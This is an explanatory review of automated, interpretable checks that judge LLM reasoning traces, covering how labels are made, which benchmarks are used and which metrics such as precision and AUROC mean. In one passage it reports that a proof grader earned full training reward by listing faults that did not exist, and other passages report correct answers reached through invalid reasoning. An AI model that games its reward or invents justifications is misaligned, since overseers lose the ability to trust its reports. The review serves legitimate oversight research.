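# Automated, interpretable checks that tell correct model reasoning from incorrect

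## Reasoning traces and the checks that judge them

A large language model usually writes out some working before answering a multi-step question. All the text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers first obtained traces by prompting models to go step by step, and recent "reasoning models" produce them on their own. People have since built automated checks to assess whether the reasoning in a trace is sound. How well these checks work is partly an open question, since a check that scores well on the examples used to build it may do much worse on new ones.

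*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a step in a trace as the smallest unit of reasoning visible in the text, such as a numbered line, a bullet point or a sentence that draws an inference. "First, compute the total cost" and "Therefore, the remaining amount is 12" are both steps, but only the second makes a claim that could be false. The error finder in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction. It splits the trace into sentences, has a language model set aside steps such as "Let us consider this approach", and checks the rest. The 13 traces used to test it ranged from 28 to 154 statements.

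A check also needs access to the reasoning trace. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues compared the access that seven providers gave. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace to both app users and developers. The other four showed app users only a summary. Of those four, Anthropic gave developers the raw trace, OpenAI and Google gave them a summary, and xAI gave them nothing. So for some widely used models, an outside checker has only the provider's summary and cannot catch an error that the summary leaves out.

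### Why anyone judges a trace

When a model is in use, nobody has the answer key. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, starts from this problem and goes through the cheap substitutes. Asking a model to critique its own answer, with no outside hint about what is wrong, tends to lower accuracy on school-maths problems. Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer measures how stable the answer is. That is little help when the model has misunderstood the question, since it will usually repeat the misunderstanding on each attempt. That leaves the trace as evidence. Some users already treat it so: eight of the nine experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed said they review traces sometimes or often. They also found the traces too long and too tangled to follow, and one asked for a tool that would go through each step and flag possible errors. (Nine people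 recruited for their experience are no guide to what ordinary users do.)

Training also needs graders, because in the usual method, reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and earns a reward for each final answer that matches the reference. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that in one prominent published case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended on the answer and the output format but not on the content of the trace. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, argue that rewarding only final answers falls short because flawed logic or lucky errors can lead to the right answer, and because a proof has no final number to compare with a key. They trained a model to score proofs at 0, 0.5 or 1 against a rubric, then used that score as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

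### Correct answers and valid traces

A final answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. A trace is valid if each step is right by the rules of the domain and the steps together support the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition close to this one. A correct answer can follow an invalid trace, and a valid trace can end in an incorrect answer. Suppose a pen costs 3 euros, and Mira buys 4 pens and pays with a 20-euro note. How much change does she get?

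| Trace | Final answer | Answer key | Answer correct? | Trace valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 20 ÷ 4 = 5; 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 | 8 | yes | no |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 7 | 7 | 8 | no | no |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 20 − 12 = 8 | 8 | 6 (misprint) | no | yes |

The trace that begins with 20 ÷ 4 contains two true equations but gives no reason to think that either has anything to do with change. Sound steps from a clear question cannot reach a false answer, so a valid trace whose answer is marked incorrect points to a fault in the key, as in the misprint example, or in the question or the grading. Such faults are fairly common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in all six, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes.

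Correct answers reached through bad reasoning are the more worrying case, and how often they occur depends a good deal on what counts as bad. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a panel of language-model judges, tuned against expert labels, to assess solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The panel marked from 8.2% of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for GPT-4.1 as shortcuts, meaning guesses, searches, or formulas that the model recalled and checked only for consistency.

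A trace can take a shortcut in this sense and still be valid. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, and it tries numbers near the sixth root until the product matches. The match establishes the answer, since a whole number factors into primes in only one way, but they still count the solution as a shortcut because it skips the number theory that the problem is meant to test. They also call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. That conclusion seems hasty, because the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had passed, and where shortcuts are rare, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the misses.

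Puduppully and colleagues made a cleaner measurement on a much more artificial task. They used iGSM, a synthetic set of school-maths problems whose generator records which quantities each answer depends on, so a program can check every step. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did. Just over half of those invalid traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors, and nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in a step. As Puduppully and colleagues warn, the rates themselves should not carry over to frontier systems. But correct answers came with invalid traces far more often once the problems got longer than the training examples, even though nothing in the set-up rewarded the models for hiding anything.

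### From a question to a flag

A check is a rule or small program that takes a question and a trace and returns either pass or fail, or a score, for a reason a person can read. When there are several checks, an aggregation rule fixed in advance combines their results into one verdict.

The iGSM checker is the simplest example of this arrangement. It parses the trace, then tests whether every name in a step was defined earlier, whether each step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. The aggregation rule is that every check must pass.

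On the pen question, the arithmetic check would fail the trace that ends in 20 − 12 = 7, and the inputs check would fail the one that divides the banknote by the number of pens. But a trace that reads 4 + 3 = 7; 20 − 7 = 13 passes all four checks, because its inputs are the right ones, its arithmetic is correct, and its last line gives an amount for the change. The checker ignores which operation joins two quantities, so, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge, it can call a trace valid when the answer is wrong. A pass from any checker means that its tests found no errors.

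*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks that run while a model is still writing and take 22 to 25 milliseconds each. It acknowledges the same limit, that a local check cannot establish that a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises. A local check can also wrongly reject a claim that holds only under the problem's own assumptions. In iGSM, 21 × 16 = 14 is true because all arithmetic there is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 counts), so a calculator using ordinary arithmetic would reject a correct step.

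Some systems produce a score instead of a pass or fail. Hegde built a detector that combines word-frequency features with four signals, including the share of stated equations that are true and whether every number in a step has a source. It outputs an estimated probability that the answer is wrong, and flags the trace as wrong if that score passes a threshold, here 0.683. One test question asks how much a woman earns from selling her ducks' eggs. The model wrongly multiplied the 16 eggs laid by the 3 eaten at breakfast, made no further mistakes, and answered 82 dollars instead of 18. The detector gave this trace a score of 0.581, so it did not flag it.

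Researchers then compare the flags with labels, which come from an answer key or a human expert and record which traces are wrong. Hegde's detector flagged 540 of 1,319 traces, and 87.6% of those had wrong answers. The model under test, the fairly old LLaMA-2-7B-chat, got 72% of all the questions wrong, so flagging traces at random would have been right about 72% of the time. Measures such as AUROC, the chance that a wrong trace gets a higher suspicion score than a correct one, don't depend on how often the model is wrong. The labels here also cover only the answer, so a check that correctly flagged the reasoning in the 20 ÷ 4 trace would be counted as raising a false alarm.

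### What "interpretable" means for a check

A check is interpretable if a person can read the rule and see why it fired. When the inputs check fails the 20 ÷ 4 trace, it can identify the line and the rule, so anyone who disagrees knows what to dispute. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, write their checks as small Python functions that return 1 or 0. They prefer a handful of these to one large function because each stays easy to read. They contrast these checks with language-model judges, which are models prompted to say whether an output is correct. Such judges are flexible, but they are inconsistent and too easily swayed by surface plausibility. Programs are dependable in the limited range of cases where they apply.

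A judge can also write out its reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Shao and colleagues saw that their proof grader could earn full reward during training by predicting the right score for a bad proof while listing faults that did not exist, so they trained a further model to check whether the faults were real. A readable rule avoids this problem because the rule a person reads is the same computation that produces the verdict. Hegde's detector is only partly readable, since a person can read each of the four signals but can less easily read the pair of statistical models that combines them with the word counts.

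This has little to do with whether the trace itself reads well. *TRACE* (2026) scores the argumentative structure of a trace, and reports that the score is wrongly high for fluent reasoning from a false premise and wrongly low for a correct answer reached by hesitant, untidy steps. A rule can also be readable without looking for errors. Zollicoffer and colleagues count question marks and hedging words and measure step lengths, which a reader can verify by hand. These features are only symptoms of errors, and they say the result is "not a proof checker".

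A trace's validity is also separate from its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects the information the model relied on. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, but one of their experiments shows why it shouldn't be inferred from a validity check. They trained a model on traces in which the first 10% of the sentences were scrambled into unreadable blocks. It still answered 98.5% of the 15-operation problems correctly, against 98.8% for the model trained on clean traces, but none of its traces passed the checker. So an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful work. Hegde, who turns a trace into a small program for testing, similarly treats the program as a hypothesis about the procedure written in the trace and makes no claim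 about the model's internal computation.

### The kinds of check and the auditor

Recomputation checks redo the arithmetic or logic in a trace. Changed-question checks alter a number in the question, apply the trace's procedure to the altered question, and compare the result with the model's new answer. Checks on wording and structure look for signs such as growing hesitancy or erratic step lengths. Other checks are programs that a language model writes after seeing labelled examples. Trained step graders (process reward models) are neural networks that score each step, and some related classifiers use the model's internal activations. Neither gives a person a rule to read, so they serve mainly as a comparison for checks that do.

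The auditor proposes the checks, chooses among them and reports how well they separate wrong traces from correct ones. It may be a person, a program or a mixture. Ren and colleagues used a mixture. A computer scientist refined the first judging prompt with a coding assistant, and the team then tuned it on 180 expert-labelled solutions and kept 120 others for a single final test. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give nearly the whole job to a language model. It writes some starting sets of checks, diagnoses their mistakes on labelled examples and proposes up to three revised sets in each of 20 rounds. The system then returns the set that best matched the labels. It can try up to sixty revisions against the same labels, so if there are few labels, one of the sets may well fit them closely without being any good at detecting bad reasoning.

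## Where the labels "correct" and "incorrect" come from

An auditor who selects the checks that best match the labels also selects for the labels' mistakes. Labels come from answer keys, people who mark each step, programs that formally verify steps, re-running a model from partway through a trace, or another model's assessment. Answer keys label answer correctness. The other sources are meant to label trace validity, but they don't all measure the same thing.

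### Answer keys

Matching final answers against a key is easy, but keys contain errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on 10 million, but 1 million is just as standard, and a model that uses 1 million is marked wrong however well it reasons. Nwadike and colleagues note that correcting faults like these can change how models rank.

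Correct answers reached through bad steps are a bigger problem for trace checks. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote to problems from four maths datasets. Among solutions with the right answer, the experts found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (harder, competition-style problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024, so these aren't current rates. The opposite case, a wrong answer with no error in the steps, came up less than 1% of the time. A wrong answer therefore almost always means that some step is wrong, but a right answer on Omni-MATH gave almost no indication of whether the steps were sound.

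### People who mark steps

Much later work builds on PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Labellers marked each step of a model's solutions to MATH problems as positive, neutral or negative. They marked a step neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They could see the final answer but not a worked solution. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

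OpenAI chose most of those solutions because its best step grader had rated them highly even though their final answers were wrong, which meant that each contained a mistake the grader had missed. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the solutions reached a correct final answer. This was a sensible use of a labelling budget, but it means the share of wrong traces in the data can't be used to estimate the base rate in ordinary use.

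To join the project, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. OpenAI kept testing labellers afterwards and removed those whose quality slipped. The 75% pass mark therefore doesn't support the inference by Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, that up to 25% of the final labels may contain errors. The real error rate could be well below 25%, or above it on problems harder than the test.

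ProcessBench has far fewer labels, each made with more care. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and asked them to find the earliest error in each solution. Even these experts hesitated over Olympiad problems, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. The team discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total, so ProcessBench doesn't test checks on the traces that experts found hardest to label. The team needed roughly 19,000 expert readings to produce 3,400 finished cases.

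Experts also often disagreed about the solutions that were kept. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the solutions finally labelled error-free, but on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, where they had to name the same step.

Yeadon and colleagues measured the same difficulty more directly. In a pilot, six annotators independently read 18 physics traces. In the main study, they compared physicists' labels with labels from a separate procedure in which two language models exchanged arguments about each trace.

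| Question | Agreement between pairs of annotators (pilot) | Agreement between physicists and models (main study) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

Picking a step at random would have given about 15% agreement on the last question in the main study. So on traces like these, a check that picks the labelled step half the time may do about as well as a second labeller. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

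Researchers can also plant errors instead of searching for them. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a chosen kind of fault, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Eight of its nine categories contain planted faults, and the ninth contains correct solutions that take different routes. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted over 92% of the modifications as correct and reasonable. If that sample is typical, up to 500 cases in the whole set could fail the same check.

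Planted errors have other drawbacks. In 758 PRMBench cases, the planted error is a redundant step, which Song and colleagues say does not affect correctness. A validity check should accept such a step, but the benchmark would count that as a missed error. Planted errors may also look different from those models make on their own, which is why Yeadon and colleagues used only natural errors.

### Programs that verify steps

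When a problem is written in a formal language, a program can label every step without human help. iGSM, the school-maths dataset that Puduppully and colleagues used, makes this easy because its traces follow a fixed grammar: each sentence names one quantity, gives it a letter, and computes it from earlier letters.

Even here the labels contain errors, because the checker ignores which operation joins two quantities. On the hardest problems, which have 23 operations, 109 of the 1,735 traces that passed every test had wrong answers. In an example from an easier level, the model needed the total number of bones in an enclosure. It multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passed because the model had read all the right quantities and done the arithmetic correctly.

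Pisano and Navigli get exact labels from planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. A planner checks whether each move is legal, leaves the goal reachable, and lies on a shortest route. This produced nearly a million labelled steps without human annotators or graphics processors. But the steps are moves translated into English, so they may not resemble the reasoning a model would write. The grades also mix correctness with efficiency, because a legal move that isn't on a shortest route gets 0.75 instead of 1.

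*LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps of ordinary mathematics by translating them into Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify, and checking whether Lean accepts each line. A faulty translation can make a correct step look wrong. One of the paper's examples uses the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The Lean version named the relevant library theorem in a form that the installed library didn't accept, so the step got the label "theorem misapplication" even though the mathematics was sound.

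### Re-running the model, or asking another one

One method that costs less in wages than human marking is to cut a trace off after a given step and have a model finish it several times. The step's score is the fraction of these continuations that reach the right answer. The Math-Shepherd dataset uses this method. Pisano and Navigli object that it measures a step's usefulness instead of its correctness, and that it takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step trace needs eighty continuations.

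The pen question from the previous section, in which Mira buys 4 pens at 3 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note, shows that a step's usefulness and correctness can differ widely. If the invalid trace 20 ÷ 4 = 5; 5 + 3 = 8 is cut after the second step, it already contains the right answer, 8. Most continuations will probably report that answer, giving a meaningless step a near-perfect score. A correct step can also get a low score if the model can't complete the remaining steps.

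Someone also has to choose the score at which a step counts as good. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to writing software tests, uses a cut-off of one half for the first step and judges most later steps by their progress relative to the step before. The researchers reviewed 450 step labels by hand and changed 46, about 10%. They could see the existing labels as they worked, and people labelling from scratch might well have disagreed with those labels more often.

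Asking a language model to label the steps is simpler. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which deals with questions that need a document search, the research team labelled 50 traces themselves and agreed with the model 84% of the time. In a second audit, by a stronger model, agreement measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that give an answer but 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The 0.12 is weak evidence, because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit and were labelled on whether they added useful information, but these are the steps a trace check is supposed to judge. Training on weak labels can also produce a weak grader. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a grader trained on pseudo-labels, which are machine-made substitutes for real step labels.

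### The "first error" when a trace backtracks

Most step labelling stops at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a trace computes x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number. Stopping at the first error works well enough when the model carries on from its mistake, but not when it goes back and fixes it.

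*AutoPRM* (2024) has annotators find the first significant error and marks everything after it as incorrect. *VersaPRM* (2025) lets a good step correct an earlier mistake. Suppose a trace for the pen question has three steps: "4 × 3 = 12", "20 − 12 = 7", and "no, 20 − 12 = 8, so the change is 8". The third step would be labeled incorrect under *AutoPRM*'s rule but could be labeled correct under *VersaPRM*'s.

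| Labelling rule | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 7 | "No, 20 − 12 = 8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues (main phase) | positive | negative | no label |
| *AutoPRM* | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| *VersaPRM* | good | bad | good |
| Yeadon and colleagues | no error | first error | no label |

Under AutoPRM's rule, a grader learns to treat a successful correction as a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues count a slip as the first error even if the trace later corrects it. They do not count exploration as an error, so a model may propose an approach, test it and drop it, but any false claim it makes along the way does count. When their pilot annotators discussed the results, they argued most about how to treat exploration.

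Labelling rules also differ on missing justifications. Yeadon and colleagues accept plausible but unsupported claims, and ProcessBench counts a gap as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* marks the first unjustified step, and suggests that this difference explains most of its grader's shortfall on ProcessBench. As evidence, it reports that the number of flags placed before the labelled step rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three stages of training. The number would also rise if the grader were just becoming too quick to flag steps, and *LeanPRM* acknowledges that nobody has yet audited the early flags to check whether this is the case.

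### How often right answers come with bad reasoning

Two studies from September 2026 found very different rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Puduppully and colleagues found invalid traces behind 31.6% of correct answers on their hardest problems (750 of 2,376). Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions. In 130 traces the answer was right and the reasoning had no error, in 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. Those 24 make up 15.6% of the 154 correct answers.

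Only two of the 24 traces were lucky, meaning they reached the answer without a valid argument. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. Seven had errors in side claims that the answer didn't need, and seven had slips in numbers or algebra that left the result unchanged. In one of the two lucky traces, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin moves a resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency actually goes down because of the added mass.

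Differences in models and tasks explain some of the gap between the studies. The iGSM models were tiny, and the high rate appeared only on problems longer than those they were trained on. More training didn't help. When a model was trained for twice as long, 29% of its correct answers on the hardest problems still had invalid traces.

The labels also depend on how a bad trace is defined. In iGSM, a single fault makes a trace invalid, and 352 of the 750 invalid traces failed because they did not parse. In one of these, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a small u, which a human reader would probably forgive. In most of the 384 traces that failed only on the problem's dependencies, the model used a wrong quantity but the answer was still correct by coincidence. In 234 traces the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, and in 119 the wrong value was later multiplied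 by zero. Such coincidences happen easily in iGSM because it has only 23 possible values and zeros are common.

For frontier models on hard questions, the physics study is the better guide. It suggests that about one in six correct solutions contains a false statement and that answers reached by luck are rare. But two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the labels required a lot of judgement, with the lead author having to settle 16 of the 24. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that they had the reference answers when they made the labels, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in traces with correct answers.

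### What a check learns from answer labels

A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a trace whenever its final answer differs from the key would flag 83 of the 107 physics traces that contain an error and none of the 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces it flags and the share of clean traces it passes, is 0.888. Eight language models that were given the traces without the key averaged 0.637. The rule would miss the other 24 flawed traces because their final answers are correct, but it would score perfectly if traces were labeled by their final answers alone.

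Judges that do read the trace can similarly rely on the answer. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the eight models the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer traces they caught rose by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence of improvement on the 24. The team then gave seven of the models a trace's own wrong answer and said it was known to be correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer, although the reasoning was identical. Human labellers for PRM800K and ProcessBench could also see the answers. They may be harder to sway than the models, but assuming so would be risky.

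Labels from answer matching can make a grader worse even at picking right answers. Lightman and colleagues trained small graders on the same solutions with different labels, then had each grader pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. Graders trained on step labels picked a right answer most often, followed by those trained on a large step grader's verdicts on whole solutions, and then those trained on answer matching. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

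In an extreme case, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that belonged to other problems. It still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly without ever writing a valid trace. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings in broth and then gave the right answer, 11. An answer label would mark that trace as correct. The model got nearly every problem of up to four operations right but only 20% of those with fifteen, so a check trained on its answer labels could score well just by passing short problems and flagging long ones. Such a check could fairly be called a predictor of wrong answers. To support the claim that it judges reasoning, its developer would need validity labels for traces with right answers, where the two kinds of label mostly disagree.

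## Measuring how well a check separates

Whatever the labels cover, comparing them with a check's flags gives four counts: wrong traces flagged, wrong traces passed, correct traces flagged and correct traces passed. Most measures in this field are ratios of these counts, and a check can look good on one ratio but useless on another.

Hegde's figures imply that the detector described earlier flags roughly 50% of wrong traces and 18% of correct ones. For example, a detector with these rates might check 1,000 traces from a weak model that is wrong 72% of the time, then 1,000 from a strong model that is wrong 5% of the time.

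| | Weak model: wrong traces | Weak model: correct traces | Strong model: wrong traces | Strong model: correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 50 | 25 | 171 |
| Passed | 360 | 230 | 25 | 779 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 50 | 950 |

### Recall, false positives and precision

Recall is the share of wrong traces that the detector flags. It flags 360 of the weak model's 720 wrong traces and 25 of the strong model's 50, so recall is 50% for both. The false-positive rate is the share of correct traces that it flags, which is 18% for both models. Neither rate depends on the base rate, because each uses only one column of the table.

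Precision, the share of flags that are right, uses two columns. It is 88% for the weak model (360 of 410 flags) and 13% for the strong model (25 of 196). The detector is the same, but the strong model produces 19 correct traces for every wrong one, so even a modest false-positive rate produces more false flags than true ones.

The likelihood ratio gives a quick way to move between base rates. It is recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.50 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.8. Multiplying the odds that a trace is wrong by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. For the strong model the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to about 1 to 7, which is the 13% again. A flag from the strong model would be right half the time only if the ratio were 19, which at 50% recall means a false-positive rate of 2.6%. (Whether 13% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers, which a later section takes up.)

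This arithmetic assumes that the check has the same recall and false-positive rate on both models. That may be optimistic, because a model that is rarely wrong probably makes subtler mistakes, and a check built on a weak model's obvious errors could well miss more of them.

### F1, macro-F1 and the ProcessBench score

Accuracy is a poor summary of these tables because a rule that gives every trace the same verdict can score higher than the detector. The detector is right on 59% of the weak model's traces, while flagging every trace would be right on 72%. It is right on 80% of the strong model's traces, while passing every trace would be right on 95%.

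F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The detector's F1 on the weak model's wrong traces is 0.64. Flagging every trace scores 0.84, so F1 for the more common class can also favour a rule that ignores the traces' content. Macro-F1 averages this F1 with a second one for the correct traces, where a pass counts as the detection. A rule that always gives the same verdict scores zero on the other class.

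| Rule | Macro-F1, weak model | Macro-F1, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| The detector | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Flag everything | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pass everything | 0.22 | 0.49 |

A check that gives every trace the same verdict, and is right for a share p of them, has a macro-F1 of p ÷ (1 + p). That is 0.33 on a balanced test set and close to 0.5 on a very lopsided one. A coin toss scores about 0.5 on a balanced set. So a macro-F1 of 0.55 means little without the scores of these trivial rules on the same traces.

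ProcessBench, the benchmark of expert-marked maths solutions, scores a check by the harmonic mean of two rates. The first is the share of flawed solutions in which the check names the exact first wrong step, and the second is the share of error-free solutions that it passes. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out this score. Researchers call it F1 too, but it doesn't use precision, so the base rate of flawed solutions doesn't affect it. A check that gives the same verdict on every solution scores zero.

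The example detector would score 0.62, the harmonic mean of 0.50 and 0.82, if it named the right step every time it flagged a wrong trace, and 0.38 if it did so only half the time. The formula weights the two rates equally, so anyone planning to use a grader needs both rates as well as the score. A grader that caught 82% of flawed solutions and passed only 50% of sound ones would also score 0.62, but it would raise 475 false alarms on the strong model's traces.

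### AUROC and the choice of threshold

Many checks give each trace a suspicion score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate across all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

The AUROC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three wrong traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong trace scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

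A pass/fail check has only two scores, so it produces many ties. In 41% of pairs of one wrong and one correct trace, the example detector flags only the wrong one, and in another 50% it gives both the same verdict. AUROC counts ties as half, so the detector's AUROC is 0.41 + 0.25 = 0.66. A second detector that flagged 32% of wrong traces and no correct ones would also have an AUROC of 0.32 + 0.34 = 0.66. On the strong model's traces, it would raise 16 flags, none of them false, while the first raises 196, of which 171 are false. AUROC doesn't distinguish the two detectors because it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use.

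A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold, is more informative than an ROC curve when wrong traces are rare. At 50% recall on the strong model's traces, a false-positive rate of 1% gives 72% precision, and a rate of 2% gives 57%. These two points almost overlap on the ROC curve. However, precision-recall curves change with the base rate, so a curve drawn from a balanced test set will greatly overstate the check's precision on a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

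### Recall quoted on its own

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how much recall can change without the auditor improving. Language models audited short Python programs written by another model, and hidden tests determined which programs were defective. All 110 defective programs had passed the visible tests, so recall here means recall on the harder bugs. Each auditor read each program several times, and a single objection in any reading was enough to flag it. A stricter rule counted only objections that the auditor graded serious enough to block the program.

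| Auditor and rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, blocking objections | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any objection | 34.5% | 19.3% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocking objections | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any objection | 59.1% | 34.0% | 1.7 |
| Three models pooled, blocking objections | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.3 |

Judged by recall alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a much worse auditor than the other model under one rule and a much better one under the second. Under the looser rule, however, the two models have nearly the same likelihood ratio. Sonnet's ratio of 1.1 is very rough because it rests on four defective and five correct programs. The two models also ran with different sampling settings, which made Sonnet's repeated readings less likely to differ. Pooling three models raised recall but raised false alarms faster.

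Changing the wording of the task had a similar effect. On scientific code, the main auditor flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones when the prompt opened with the whole research problem. It objected to some correct programs because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong reworded the prompt to ask only about that step, the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Recall dropped by 15 points but the likelihood ratio rose from 1.3 to 2.0, so choosing by recall alone would have favored the worse prompt.

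Recall also depends on which faults are in the test set. A program that traced every reported number back to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared throughout the report and its records. Its overall recall was 66%, but a different mix of these two faults could have produced any figure from 0 to 100%.

False-positive rates have a similar weakness, because an item labeled "correct" may contain errors. The model auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, an apparent false-positive rate of 16%. Eight of those flags identified real defects in how the study had built the reports, which leaves four mistakes, or 5%. An AI agent ran these studies and no human rated anything, so the judgment that those eight flags were right would benefit from an independent check.

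### Pooled and within-problem AUROC

Suppose a test set has an easy question and a hard one, with ten traces each. One trace of the easy question is wrong, and nine traces of the hard question are wrong. The hard question is also longer. A check that uses question length as its suspicion score gives every trace of the same question the same score and measures nothing about the reasoning.

Pairing each wrong trace with each correct one gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the wrong trace comes from the hard question and the correct one from the easy question, so the check ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both traces come from the same question and their scores tie. In the last pair, the questions are reversed, so the check ranks the traces incorrectly. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90. The within-problem AUROC, computed for each question separately and then averaged, is 0.50.

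The pooled figure can be the right one for deciding which questions to send to a person, because a good guess at difficulty is useful there. Only the within-problem figure is relevant for choosing among several attempts at one question, or for claiming that a check assesses reasoning.

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) used the within-problem measure on 33,209 traces that twelve models wrote for 586 questions. It also kept all traces of a question on the same side of every train-test split. Its best classifiers, which use patterns in the phrases that open sentences, reached about 0.70 when trained on all the benchmarks together. Trace length reached 0.55 at best, and asking a model whether its own trace was correct reached 0.51, close to chance.

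Even on this measure, a classifier could beat 0.5 partly by recognising the models that are usually right. The traces for each question came from twelve models of different strength, and the features used by one of the 0.70 classifiers could also predict, with 80% accuracy, which model wrote a trace. Comparing traces by the same model on the same question would rule out this shortcut.

A question whose traces are all correct or all wrong doesn't count toward the within-problem figure. On two of the six benchmarks, about 95% of traces were correct, so many questions may have been excluded or had only one wrong trace to compare against. An average can also hide large differences. One feature, the balance between committing and hesitant phrases, had an AUROC of 0.76 on easy questions and 0.48 on hard ones.

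### Sampling error

Small test sets make all these figures unreliable. For AUROC, the usual quick estimate of the standard error is the Hanley–McNeil formula. With w wrong traces, c correct traces and an AUROC of A, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (w × c)

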